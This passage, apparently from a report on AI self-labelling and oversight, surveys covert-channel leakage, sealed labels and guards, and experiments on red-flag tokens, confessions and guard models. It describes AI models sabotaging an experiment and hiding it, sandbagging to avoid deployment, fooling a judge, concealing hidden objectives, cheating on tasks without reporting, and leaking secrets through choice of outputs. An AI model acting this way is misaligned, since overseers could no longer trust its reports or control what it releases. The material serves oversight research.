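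Even careful checking leaves the one-bit-per-message channel open, because the officer would approve a true and public sentence such as "Berth 7 is open" regardless of what secret led the assistant to propose it. Approving proposals out of habit is worse, because the model then effectively controls the fixed label.

Woodward also discusses a case closer to self-labelling. A B1 computer that handles Confidential and Secret data sends a file labelled Confidential to an A1 computer, which has passed a much stricter evaluation. The A1 computer has no guarantee that the weaker machine kept its two levels apart. To remain trustworthy, it must give the file a fixed label of Secret, though it can keep "Confidential" as the information label. The general rule is to assume that anything a source sends may contain the most sensitive data it holds, unless there is good reason to trust it to keep levels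 separate. For a language model, the fixed label would then be the join of the labels on everything it has read and on any secret documents in its training data.

Woodward suggests another use for information labels that doesn't require trusting the program. If suspect software carries a unique marking, every file it modifies inherits the marking, and a regular scan will find those files. A "written by the assistant" marking would likewise let an organisation trace a model's outputs through later copies and edits.

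Floating labels did decide access in some designs. The Chinese Wall policy, which Brewer and Nash described for British stock-market analysts, bars anyone who has inside information about one company from dealing with its competitors. Williams models the policy by giving each analyst an information label that starts empty and gains a company's name whenever the analyst reads that company's data. The system blocks any read that would put two companies from the same industry in one label. If a bank's name went missing from the label, the analyst could read a rival bank's secrets, which would breach the policy. The design is reasonable only because the system maintains the label and the analyst can't edit it.

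### Secrecy and correctness have different limits

According to Gligor's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993), a major tenet of trusted computer systems is that untrusted applications can run on a trusted base without undue loss of security.

Irvine and Levin, in *A Cautionary Note Regarding the Data Integrity Capacity of Certain Secure Systems*, show that combining a carefully built reference monitor with ordinary commercial applications protects secrecy much better than correctness. The monitor can protect secrets across the range of levels it can handle, even if the applications are malicious, because it checks every attempt to move data between levels. But once an application has permission to change a file, the monitor cannot check whether the change is correct.

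They turn this into a measure called integrity capacity. Take a path *p* along which data pass from one component to the next, beginning or ending at the user's interface. In their more conservative definition, the path is only as reliable as its least reliable component, and the system is as reliable as its best path. If the integrity levels form a simple scale, then

capacity = the maximum, over all paths *p*, of the minimum integrity of any component in *p*

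Suppose an archive and a display screen both have high integrity, but a low-integrity assistant fetches every document from the archive and shows it on the screen. Every path from the archive to the screen passes through the assistant, so the capacity is low, and a better archive would not raise it.

The same limit applies to labels. The monitor can keep a Secret memo on the Secret side of the system whatever the assistant does, but it cannot ensure that the assistant labels the memo correctly.

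Irvine and Levin rate commercial software as low-assurance largely because evaluators below class B2 do not search the code for hidden functions. They point out that some versions of Microsoft Excel contained a concealed flight simulator. The programmers meant no harm, but the simulator shows how much can go unnoticed in a widely used product. A language model is even harder to inspect for hidden behaviour, because its developers did not write most of that behaviour as code.

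Gligor adds that covert channels can carry bad instructions upwards as well as secrets downwards. In his example, an untrusted accounts-payable program prints cheques at a high integrity level. A user at a lower level can influence which cheques it prints by sending covert signals to a Trojan horse inside it. A program that assigns labels would be as attractive a target. Blocking its ordinary access to untrustworthy text would not protect it if somebody could still signal to it through a covert channel.

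Irvine and Levin say a system can still achieve high integrity if every component is high-assurance, or if the system protects important data from modification while they pass through weaker components. Database designers had already used the second approach to protect labels.

### Sealed labels in an untrusted database

Commercial database software was too large and complicated for anybody to prove it secure, but rewriting it would have been expensive. Two papers at the same 1984 symposium developed a way around this: Graubart (1984), in *The Integrity-Lock Approach to Secure Database Management*, and Denning (1984), in *Cryptographic Checksums for Multilevel Database Security*. The basic design puts a small trusted filter between the users and an ordinary database:

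1. When a user stores a record, the filter attaches the label. It then computes a cryptographic checksum, a short code that depends on the record, the label and a secret key. The database does not have the key.
2. The database stores all three items and does the searching.
3. When the database returns a record, the filter recomputes the checksum. A mismatch means that something has altered the record or its label, and the filter rejects it.
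4. The filter compares the label with the user's clearance and passes on only what the user may see.

The database cannot relabel a Secret record as Unclassified, or swap the labels of two records, because it can't produce a matching checksum. But the checksum doesn't show that a label was right in the first place. In the basic design, it also doesn't show that a record is current, since an old version's checksum is still valid.

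A malicious database can also leak secrets without changing any labels, because it holds all the records and selects which ones to return. If eight Unclassified records match an uncleared user's query, the database can return any of 2⁸ = 256 subsets, and an accomplice who knows what to expect can read eight bits from the selection. Returning all eight in a chosen order can convey about 15 bits, since there are 40,320 possible orders. The filter lets all these records through because each one is genuine and its label is accurate and intact.

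In a later paper, Denning explains that the trusted filter and checksums stop users from getting data above their clearance and stop Trojan horses from releasing classified records under false labels. They don't stop users from inferring classified data, or Trojan horses from leaking it through their choice of results. Denning solves the inference problem with a "commutative filter", which gives users the same result they would get from a database containing only what they are allowed to see. For instance, an uncleared user who asks how many vessels are in port would get a count that leaves out the secret ones. Denning states that this technique does not solve the Trojan horse leakage problem.

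Sealed labels would be useful around a language model. If trusted software seals each paragraph with its label before an assistant retrieves it, the assistant can pass the paragraph on but can't relabel it. The seal matches only an exact copy, so if the assistant paraphrases, somebody has to label the new text. An assistant that only copies sealed Unclassified paragraphs can still signal through its choice of paragraphs, just as the database can.

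### Guards, word filters and reviewers

Organisations have to release some information from their secret systems, and they usually send everything they release through one controlled exit. A mail guard is a computer between a more sensitive network and a less sensitive one that forwards an outgoing message only if it passes a set of checks. These typically cover the addressees, the format, the label and a list of forbidden words. In stricter arrangements a person also reads the message. Both the guard and the person are trusted downgraders. Such equipment is now called a cross-domain solution.

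A word filter is simple enough to verify, but the presence of particular words has little to do with whether a message is sensitive. A filter that looks for the ship's name would pass "Berth 4 will be free from Wednesday", which gives away the sailing date, and block a crew member's birthday greeting that mentions the ship. A label check depends on the label being correct, so if the assistant writes the label, the guard gives no protection against mislabeling.

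Proctor and Neumann (1992) write in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* that all downgrading exploits a covert channel, even when the release is legitimate, because other information often goes out unacknowledged with the intended data. A Trojan horse can arrange for that information to be valuable. They conclude that no multilevel system can automate legitimate downgrading and still avoid all covert channels, and they think it reasonable to insist that a person perform some critical step.

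They propose a similar rule for printouts from a computer that handles a group of levels and may leak between them. A printout labeled at the highest level in the group can leave without review, but a person must confirm any lower label. A system could treat a model's labels for its own outputs the same way, accepting the highest label without review and sending every lower one to a person.

The reviewer must see exactly what the system will release. Otherwise a Trojan horse could display a harmless text and send a different one. Secure systems guard against this with a trusted path, a connection between the user and the trusted software that no other program can imitate.

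Even when a display shows a picture faithfully, a reviewer can miss information hidden in it. In 1992 Kurak and McHugh pointed out that somebody could hide information in a top secret image and recover it after the image was declassified. *The image downgrading problem*, a web page about their result, shows a photograph of an Arctic hare that contains a hidden photograph of an F-15 fighter. A reviewer would see only the hare, find nothing sensitive and approve the release, and the recipient could then extract the photograph of the F-15.

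More careful reviewers would not solve this problem, because they cannot see the hidden picture. A self-label of "Unclassified: photograph of a hare" would correctly describe everything they can see. Reviewers would need to know where the file had been, and in particular whether any untrusted program with access to secrets had been able to alter it. A photograph straight from a camera in a public park is safe to release because of its origin rather than its appearance.

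### How slow a leak has to be

The Orange Book accepts that practical systems will leak a little. Closing a covert channel usually slows the system down for legitimate users, so its guideline grades channels by speed:

| Speed of the channel | Orange Book guideline | Time to leak a 128-bit key at this speed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | Anything faster is "high", because many terminals of the time ran at about this speed | 1.3 seconds |
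| 1 bit per second | Anything slower is acceptable in most settings | About 2 minutes |
| 0.1 bits per second | The system should be able to record the use of anything faster | About 21 minutes |

Proctor and Neumann read the lower two figures as requirements. They say a B2 system must avoid storage channels faster than 1 bit per second and be able to audit those faster than 0.1 bits per second. Storage channels carry signals through something that one program can change and another can observe. B3 systems must meet the same limits for timing channels, which carry signals through how long operations take. B1 systems have labels but no restrictions on covert channels.

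Proctor and Neumann object that slowing a leak does not stop it. Designers often slow a channel by adding noise, which makes many of the received bits wrong. In one of Proctor and Neumann's examples, a channel appears to carry one bit per second, but noise reduces the usable rate to a millionth of a bit per second. A spy could still use it to get the answer to a yes-or-no question in almost twelve days.

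Proctor and Neumann's other example is a channel that delivers one bit about every seventeen minutes, with a 25 per cent chance that the bit is wrong. The spy's program sends the same answer repeatedly, and the spy believes whichever version arrives more often. Proctor and Neumann say that the spy reaches 99 per cent confidence after around five hours. Their figure is about right, since nineteen transmissions take about five and a quarter hours and the majority is correct about 99 per cent of the time.

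Whether such delays help depends on how long the secret matters. The day the naval vessel sails can be encoded in three bits. The second channel, sending each bit nineteen times, would leak them in about sixteen hours, which is soon enough if the vessel sails later in the week. The first channel would take about 35 days, and the vessel would already have sailed. Proctor and Neumann allow an exception for secrets that expire before they can leak. They also tolerate covert channels where every user is cleared for all the data, or where experts have checked every program for Trojan horses. They do not think these exceptions cover most installations, and they would rather give each level its own processor than accept the leaks.

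The thresholds are a poor guide for self-labels. The channel that leaks a 128-bit key in just over two hours, at one harmless message a minute, runs at about 0.017 bits per second. That is well under both limits, so the guideline would not even call for an audit capability. A thousand copies of the assistant sharing the work would leak about 17 bits per second. The Orange Book was written for one computer in one building, and it is not obvious how to apply its figures to a service that runs in many copies.

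Auditing is also harder to apply to an AI assistant. An operating system can log each use of a function known to leak, and someone can check the log for unusual patterns. But every output of an assistant uses the channel in question, and an honest assistant also releases some messages and withholds others, so misuse is harder to spot.

### Programs that could not judge content

The military record is strongest on how to handle a label that might be wrong. It has very little evidence of how often a program would judge its own output correctly, because ordinary programs made no such judgement. Williams wrote in 1992 that security models contained strategies for keeping labels accurate, but that nobody had explicitly modelled label accuracy. Woodward recommends using the information label as a guide to downgrading, but reports no trial of how often analysts accepted a wrong label.

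The designers treated every application as a possible Trojan horse, so the record also has nothing on intermediate cases, such as a model that labels correctly 99 times in 100 and could save a reviewer a lot of work. On the other hand, an attacker had to write a Trojan horse and get it installed, but may be able to redirect a language model with a paragraph of text in a document it reads.

Military experience with labels is also almost entirely about protecting secrets. Evidence about safety labels, and about how accurately models label their own outputs in general, has to come from testing the models.

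## Experiments with models trained to flag their own output

Since 2023, researchers have trained language models to flag problems in their own answers and measured how often the flags are wrong. The main experiments concern dangerous content and failures to follow instructions, so their error rates apply only by analogy to a model handling a Secret file.

### A token that means "harmful"

Language models write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) trained a model to produce a "red flag" token whenever it was writing something harmful or was about to. They chose a token that the model's makers had reserved but never used. The provider's software can watch for this token and hold back the answer before the user sees it.

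Developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests, which means replacing an entire harmful answer with a different one. The red flag adds one token and leaves the rest of the answer unchanged. If a user bypasses the model's refusals, the model may still output the flag.

The training data are harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection for safety testing, with 32 harmful answers to each, plus 5,000 harmless prompts. For a harmful request *x* and a harmful answer *y*, the training program picks a random position *i* in the answer, usually near the start, and inserts the flag *F* there. *y*(<*j*) is the part of the answer before position *j*, and *y*(≥*i*) is the part from *i* onwards. *P* denotes the probabilities of the model in training, and *P*₀ those of the original model. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses.

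The flag loss teaches the model to raise the flag:

*L*(flag) = −Σ log *P*(*F* | *x*, *y*(<*j*)), summed over *j* from *k* to *i*

A position adds 6.9 to this loss if the flag has probability 0.001 there, but only 0.7 if the probability is 0.5. For two of the models, the offset *k* skips the first 16 tokens of the answer so that there is some text to judge.

The continuation loss keeps the rest of the answer the same once the flag has appeared:

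*L*(continuation) = KL( *P*(*y*(≥*i*) | *x*, *y*(<*i*), *F*) ‖ *P*₀(*y*(≥*i*) | *x*, *y*(<*i*)) )

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and is zero when they are identical. The benign loss applies the same measure to a harmless prompt *a* and its answer *b*:

*L*(benign) = KL( *P*(*b* | *a*) ‖ *P*₀(*b* | *a*) )

The original model almost never produces the reserved token, so this loss also discourages the flag on harmless text. The total loss is 8 *L*(benign) + *L*(continuation) + 3 *L*(flag). None of these terms makes a harmful answer more likely, so a developer can use the total loss alongside refusal training.

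### Reading the probability instead of waiting for the flag

Xhonneux's team has the provider read the token's probability at every step and raise an alarm if it ever passes a threshold, rather than wait for the model to emit the token. They set the threshold at 0.001 for Llama 3.2 and Phi-3.5 and at 0.01 for Mistral, all small open models.

These methods give very different results. If the flag token's probability stays just above 0.001 for a hundred tokens in a row, the model emits the flag in only about one answer in ten, since 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095. The threshold check catches every such answer. It also works on text that the model did not write, where the model cannot emit a flag. A provider who prefers visible flags can add a constant to the flag token's score before the software picks a token. Adding about 6.9 raises a probability of 0.001 to one half.

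In these experiments, the provider determines the label by measuring a probability in the model and decides how strict the threshold should be. Chance in sampling therefore can't suppress the label. But the probability still comes from the model's own weights, and any later training that pushes it below the threshold will stop the label from being applied.

### How well the red flag worked

Xhonneux and colleagues tested the models on 159 harmful HarmBench requests under four types of attack: pre-filling, sampling, continuous attacks and refusal-vector ablation. The defence was close to perfect against pre-filling and sampling on all three models. Ablation stopped Mistral and Phi from flagging their output, but not Llama. Continuous attacks extracted coherent harmful answers from Mistral. On Llama they often produced incoherent text, which makes the result hard to interpret.

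These defence success rates do not measure label accuracy, because a defence counts as successful if the model refuses or if the flag passes its threshold. A refusal with no flag therefore scores the same as a flagged answer. The flag clearly contributed, because the defence succeeded with the trained models in cases where the original models had complied. But the flag can also appear on safe text. Training it to appear early makes the model judge the request more than the answer, which raises the flag's probability in refusals too. A flag on a refusal is a wrong label for the output, although it would not matter to a provider who only wants to stop attacks.

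Xhonneux and colleagues measured false positives on 159 harmless prompts, 40 of them worded much like HarmBench requests. Their curve for a version of Llama that an attacker has fine-tuned shows that, as usual, a lower threshold catches more harmful answers but also flags more harmless ones. The sample is too small to establish a very low false-positive rate, because the true rate could be nearly 2 per cent even if a threshold flagged none of the prompts. If one answer in a thousand is harmful, that rate would produce about twenty false alarms for each real one.

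The method is not meant to cover users who hold the model's weights, because they can read a harmful answer whether or not it is flagged. Xhonneux and colleagues included continuous attacks and ablation, which need access to the weights, only to find the method's limits. Customers who fine-tune a model through the provider's own service are a more realistic threat. To counter them, the provider can store the flag training as a separate set of weight changes and reapply it after the customer has finished. On Llama, this restored much of the detection and did little damage to honest customisation. A model tuned on school mathematics scored 61.0 per cent without the reapplied changes and 62.2 per cent with them.

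Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, are more pessimistic about flags that a model learns late. They report that tags taught by fine-tuning fail after harmless further fine-tuning, and they instead put their own tags into the text the model first learned language from. The tags, heavy filtering of that text and other changes together cut the success rate of attacks from 38.8 to 8.4 per cent. The two results are compatible, because flag training doesn't need to survive a change to the model if the provider remembers to repeat it after every change.

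Earlier designs put the flag in a fixed place. Wang and colleagues introduced Self-Guard in 2023, which Xhonneux and colleagues describe as a two-stage method that trains a model to end every answer with a flag marking it as harmful or harmless. Wang and colleagues tested it on a fixed set of attack prompts. A flag at the end can take the whole answer into account, but it comes too late if the provider displays text as the model writes it. Xhonneux and colleagues also tried fixing their own flag at the start. That version did about as well against most attacks but much worse after a fine-tuning attack, even when they applied the add-on several times.

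### Confessions

Besides marking content with a red flag, a model can report on its own conduct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that answers and then, when prompted by a system message, writes a second output called a confession. The confession lists every explicit and implicit instruction the answer should have satisfied, assesses whether the answer satisfied each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

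In training, a separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats on a task and admits it keeps any reward from cheating and also receives the confession reward. The reward model can score the confession without advance information about whether the answer broke a rule.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and did not confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. This appears to include cases where the model followed its instructions, so if it had broken them in half of all cases, it would have left 8.8 per cent of its violations unreported. OpenAI charts the false confessions but does not state an average. It attributes nearly all the missed violations to real confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not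 noticed its mistake.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had behaved well, training changed little, because the untrained model already reported no violations most of the time. When it had behaved badly, the trained model was much more likely to name the instruction it had broken and less likely to say it was unsure. This gain is useful, but it could come from more thorough reporting rather than less concealment. The test tasks gave the model reasons to misbehave in its answer but no obvious reason to lie about it afterwards.

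On one test, confessions fell short more often after training. The model was told that a score above 50 per cent would prevent its deployment, a kind of warning that leads some models to answer badly on purpose. In most of these cases the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline, but they matter a good deal for a label, because deliberate wrong answers call for different handling from mistakes.

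### Training a model to admit a hidden objective

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested self-reports in a setting where the model had a reason to lie. They trained GPT-4.1 on examples in which it answers a school-level question, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies truthfully. The training set has 385 questions, each appearing with a correct answer in one example and a wrong answer in another.

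The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a hidden objective that its instructions told it to keep strictly confidential. In one, it had to plan a group's day trip while secretly sharing the user's location with an outside email address. In another, it had to act as a tutor and get the student to hand over an email address. Afterwards an interrogator asked the model whether it had a hidden objective and what it was.

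| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score for detecting a hidden objective | 0 | 0.98 |
| Details of the objective recovered | 0% | 28% to 100%, depending on the task |
| System instructions followed when the user contradicts them | 72% | 61% |

The F1 score combines the share of hidden objectives that the model admits with the share of its admissions that are true. The rate of false admissions was between 0 and 1 per cent, so a score of 0.98 implies that the model denied its objective in roughly 3 or 4 per cent of cases. On three of the four tasks, the model revealed just as many details when it also had an innocent cover story to offer. Training did not significantly change how often the model completed the hidden objective or evaded a monitor.

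The result depends on training details that a developer could easily get wrong. When Li and colleagues trained the model only on the admissions, with the wrong answers already supplied, most of the benefit disappeared. The model had to learn to admit mistakes that it made itself. They also tested hard questions that the model reliably got wrong, and found that the admissions had to match the model's own apparent assessment of its answers. Training it to give the factually correct verdict instead mostly removed the effect. This is a problem for labelling, which aims to match the facts, but it makes sense if the training works by strengthening the link between the model's own assessment and its report.

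The interrogation worked best when it started with multiple-choice questions and then became more open-ended. Asking for the secret objective straight away led to more denials. Questions about whether the model had done harm worked worst, partly because some of the objectives, such as booking expensive flights, were not clearly harmful.

Li and colleagues think the drop from 72 to 61 per cent contributed to the result but was probably not the main cause. The hidden objective came with an order to keep it secret, so a model that obeys its instructions less will also confess more. The same weakening might lead a model that guards secrets to disclose material its instructions tell it to protect. In a 2026 follow-up, Chaurasia, Tan and Li note that the trained model also makes more factual mistakes on questions like those in the training set, which is unsurprising given that half of its training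 answers were wrong.

A model may be better placed than an outside reader to report on its own answer. Barak and colleagues suggest that a confessing model can draw on the internal computation behind its answer, but say they have not yet measured how much this helps. Li and colleagues have some evidence from questioning their trained model about tasks that the untrained GPT-4.1 had carried out. Compared with its reports on its own tasks, the model detected hidden objectives slightly less well, recovered noticeably fewer details, and was no longer robust to cover stories. This suggests that a model has some advantage in reporting on itself, though a fairly small one for the yes-or-no question of whether there was a hidden objective. The size of that advantage matters when deciding whether to use a separate model as the labeller.

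### What a missing flag means

When a model can flag its own output but doesn't, a reader can't tell from the output whether the content is safe, the model misjudged it, or the model is concealing something.

How reassuring the silence is depends on which of the explanations is likely. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are harmful, *m* the share of harmful outputs that the model fails to flag and *f* the share of safe outputs that it flags by mistake. The chance that an unflagged output is harmful is

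*pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

If 1 per cent of outputs are harmful (*p*) and the model wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones (*f*), a cooperative model that misses 4 per cent of harmful outputs (*m*) leaves about one harmful output in every 2,450 unflagged ones. If the model conceals everything harmful, *m* is 100 per cent and the figure is about one in 99. A reader can't tell from an individual unflagged output which figure applies.

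Self-Guard tags every answer, so a missing tag must be a malfunction, though a system still needs a rule for handling unlabelled items. An incorrect "harmless" tag could still be either a mistake or concealment. But it is a false statement rather than an omission, which may make it easier to use as evidence against the model in an audit.

A model's report can also be true but leave out what matters. Anthropic found a case in which Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment it was running for an AI lab, replaced the vectors the experiment needed with zeros, and let the run appear successful. It disclosed this only when someone directly asked it to attest to what it had done. A standing request for a confession would help here, since the model has to answer it every time, but Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may confess truthfully to what it is asked about and omit problems nobody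 thought to ask about.

Other omissions come from disagreement about the rules. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers hacking tests in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters without leaving a defined area. Every model tested broke the rules at least some of the time. When AISI asked the models about it afterwards, they did not reliably acknowledge what they had done, and they called it wrong less than half the time. Often a model described the action accurately but said it was allowed.

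These models had no special training in self-report, so AISI's result doesn't contradict OpenAI's. It does suggest asking a model for the facts separately from its judgment of them. An overseer can act on the statement "I searched the internet for the solution" even if the model adds that this was permitted. For a sensitivity label, the equivalent would be for the model to list the sources behind its answer and for somebody else to decide the level.

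### When a flag costs the model reward

Models learn from rewards, and a flag can easily become expensive. Suppose a harmful answer earns a reward *R* if it reaches the user, and a flag stops it from getting there. A model that raises the flag with probability *q* can expect

*R*(1 − *q*)

which is largest when *q* is zero. Training will therefore push the flag's probability down. Nobody has to intend this. A provider who blocks flagged answers and then trains the model on user ratings has set it up already, because users don't give good ratings to answers they never receive. The red flag experiments avoided the problem by training on examples and not on ratings, but a provider could reintroduce it in the next round of training.

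Selecting answers by their flags has a similar effect without any training. At each step, Maini and colleagues' software chooses the continuation least likely to trigger the harm tag. This favours harmless text, but it also favours harmful text that the model fails to recognise, and the tag then gives no further information about those cases.

OpenAI responds to this problem by rewarding the model's report, or confession, separately. Barak and colleagues give the example of a programming task so hard that the model has a 10 per cent chance of solving it and a 50 per cent chance of fooling the tests, so cheating is more likely to be rewarded. In the confession, the model can show how it fooled the tests, which is easy to do and to check. Even if a false denial would get past the judge half the time, admitting the cheating earns more reward on average if the judge accepts the admission more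 than half the time.

OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting words. The task was to write a letter in sentences of alternately 12 and 18 words. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and this fooled the judge more and more often. The same judge scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate during training, until they reported nearly all of the model's failures. This is the best evidence so far that separate rewards work as intended, because the model had found a way to deceive the judge and still did better by confessing.

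But a false word count is easy to check once somebody has pointed it out. More generally, let *a* be the chance that the judge accepts a true admission and *d* the chance that it notices a violation the report leaves out. Admitting pays better only if

*a* > 1 − *d*

If the judge notices an unreported violation half the time (*d* = 0.5), a true admission only has to convince it more than half the time (*a* > 0.5) for honesty to be the better strategy. But suppose the port assistant has let the Secret file decide whether it posts the public sentence "Berth 7 is open". A judge that reads that sentence and a clean report has almost no evidence of the violation. If it notices the problem 2 per cent of the time, a true admission has to convince it more than 98 per cent of the time. The incentive to report honestly is therefore weakest for the violations that are hardest to see, which are the ones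 where an overseer most needs the report.

The separation also has to hold once people act on the confessions. OpenAI presents confessions as a tool for monitoring and diagnosis, and monitoring is of little use if nobody acts on it. If developers use confessions to find bad answers and then train the model against those answers, an admission again reduces the model's reward, only a step later. They could instead act without feeding the result back into training, for instance by withholding the answer or repairing a faulty test. It is unclear whether a company under commercial pressure would keep to that for years.

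### How much cooperation varies between models

Relying on a model to flag its own output depends on how inclined it is to cooperate, and current models differ widely. The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026, covers 20 models and gives the average share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8 per cent (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The developer is not a reliable guide to a model's rate, since Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent.

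These rates measure how often models cheat, but a labelling test would also have to measure whether they report it afterwards. Suppose one model cheats in 628 runs out of 1,000 and reports every case, while another cheats in 8 and reports none. The second behaves far better, but only the first can be relied on to label its own cheating. The tracker's score counts only the cheating, although one of its scenarios touches on reporting. In that scenario, as Faisal describes it, an agent had to free up space in a shared store, deleted a large file that another team was using, and finished without filing a report.

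Low rates of cheating also make reports harder to test. At 0.8 per cent, a thousand runs produce about eight cases, far too few to distinguish a model that reports 95 per cent of its violations from one that reports 75 per cent. Testers would have to provoke misbehaviour, as OpenAI did, and assume that the model reports provoked and unprovoked misbehaviour in the same way.

Still, cheating and mislabelling are probably somewhat connected, because both can come from training that rewards the appearance of success. A model at the bottom of Gray Swan's table would therefore be a poor choice for labelling its own output.

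### Models that do not cooperate

Even a very large test says little about a model that labels its output correctly only while somebody is testing it.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a one in a hundred chance that a model will conceal harmful output in use whenever doing so serves its goal. The developer runs a test in which a cooperative model would flag 98 per cent of harmful outputs. A concealing model that recognises the test will also flag 98 per cent. Since the developer would see the same result from either model, the estimate should stay at one in a hundred, however many test cases the developer adds. A test helps only to the extent that a concealing model would do worse on it.

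Li and colleagues come closest to meeting this objection, because their model always concealed its objective before training and rarely did so afterwards. But it concealed the objective because it was prompted to. They caution that a prompt is a fairly weak incentive, and that the results might differ for an objective the model acquired during training. A model might also pursue such an objective without being able to put it into words, in which case it could not report the objective accurately even if it were honest.

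If someone has trained a model to mislabel its outputs only when a secret phrase appears, testers would have to find the phrase to see the mislabeling. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁴ possible six-word phrases.

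## Experiments with separate models as labellers

A separate model that labels an assistant's output loses no reward by flagging it and doesn't necessarily share the assistant's goals. But it sees less than the assistant did and may misread the same texts. Most of the evidence on how well such labellers work concerns dangerous content.

### How a guard model works

A guard model is a language model that gives a safety label to a user's request or another model's answer. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of guard models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

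One version, Generative Qwen3Guard, labels an answer only after it is complete. Its prompt contains a safety policy, a list of harm categories and the conversation. It outputs "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", the category of harm, and whether the answer was a refusal.

The other version, Stream Qwen3Guard, labels every token while the assistant is still writing. A small classifier turns the guard's internal state after each token into probabilities for the three labels. The system raises an alarm when two tokens in a row are labelled unsafe or controversial.

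The training set has 1.19 million examples. People labelled some of them, and other Qwen models labelled the rest by vote. To find controversial cases, the team split the data in half and trained two models on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe ones. Where the two disagreed about a text in the other half, the team marked it controversial. Token labels took more work, because people rarely agree on the exact word at which an answer becomes harmful:

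1. Cut a harmful answer off after a given token and let several language models finish it.
2. Check whether Generative Qwen3Guard calls at least 85 per cent of the completions unsafe or controversial.
3. Ask a larger model whether the cut-off text is already unsafe as it stands.
4. Find the first token that meets both tests, and give it and everything after it the answer's label.

Zhao and colleagues tested the result on 813 answers in which people had marked the first bad sentence. The streaming guard's first alarm fell in that sentence nearly 86 per cent of the time.

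Guard developers usually report F1 scores, calculated from recall (the share of harmful texts caught) and precision (the share of alarms that are right):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On seven English sets of model answers, the largest generative guard averages 83.9 out of 100 and the largest streaming guard 81.1. These averages are somewhat inflated, because for each set they use whichever treatment of "controversial" scores better. On sets of user requests, that choice changes the scores a lot. The largest generative guard scores 91.4 on Aegis if controversial counts as unsafe and 76.0 if it counts as safe. On ToxicChat, the same two settings give 68.9 and 82.8. The people who built the two sets evidently had different standards for what counts as unsafe, so no single setting could match both.

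Newer guards have improved little on such tests. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) introduces LLaDA-Guard, which scores a text by how well the model can reconstruct it when assuming it is safe or unsafe. Its overall F1 of 84.91 was the best in a comparison with existing guards, but WildGuard, from 2024, scored 84.83 and Qwen3Guard 82.75. Larger guards aren't much better either. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a guard with 0.3 billion parameters that averages 87.7 on user requests, 1.7 points below the best model tested. Disagreement about what counts as harmful may partly explain this plateau.

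A guard with an F1 in the mid-80s can still miss many harmful answers. If its recall and precision are both 84 per cent, it misses about one in six. Some older guards do much worse. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that the original Llama Guard missed an average of 58.2 per cent of harmful answers across five public benchmarks.

### Leniency towards the model's own text

A developer without a specialised guard might ask the assistant to check its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten models' answers depend on how the developer asks. In one experiment, a model wrote a fix for a software fault and then rated whether the fix was correct, either in the same response, in its next turn, or in a new conversation where the fix appeared as text from the user. The researchers ran the software's own tests to find out which fixes worked.

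The models rated a working fix above a broken one in 99 per cent of pairs in a new conversation, 92 per cent in the next turn and 89 per cent in the same response. The decline came mainly from higher ratings for broken fixes. In another experiment, a planted comment had led the model to write insecure code, and in one setting the model was five times more likely to approve the code when it appeared as its own. The experiment most relevant to secrets used a simulated office in which Claude Opus 4 could forward confidential documents. The model sometimes rated a disclosure 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the same disclosure was its own earlier action.

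The problem arose mainly when the text sat in the model's own part of the conversation, so a fresh copy of the same model avoids most of it. Telling a model "you wrote this" made little difference. Developers could easily miss the problem, because many test their monitors on ready-made examples that another model wrote. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated another model's fixes, all the formats scored 99 per cent.

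It is less clear whether models favour others from the same developer. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies that find such a preference, some of them after adjusting for the possibility that the favoured answers are better. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models support people in crisis, had three judges score 25 models and separated each judge's general leniency from any favour to its own developer's models. Llama 4 Maverick was more lenient than Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.134, while no judge's score for its own developer's models differed from the expected value by more than 0.012. At least on that task, the choice of judge affected scores far more than whether the judge and the model it scored shared a developer.

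### Shared mistakes

Even a labeller with no favouritism will pass an error that it would have made itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random. In a set of 349 models, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent at random. Sharing a developer raised agreement by 2 to 7 percentage points. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different developers.

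Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured what this does to a panel of judges that each decide which of two answers is better. With *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation *ρ*, the panel carries about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

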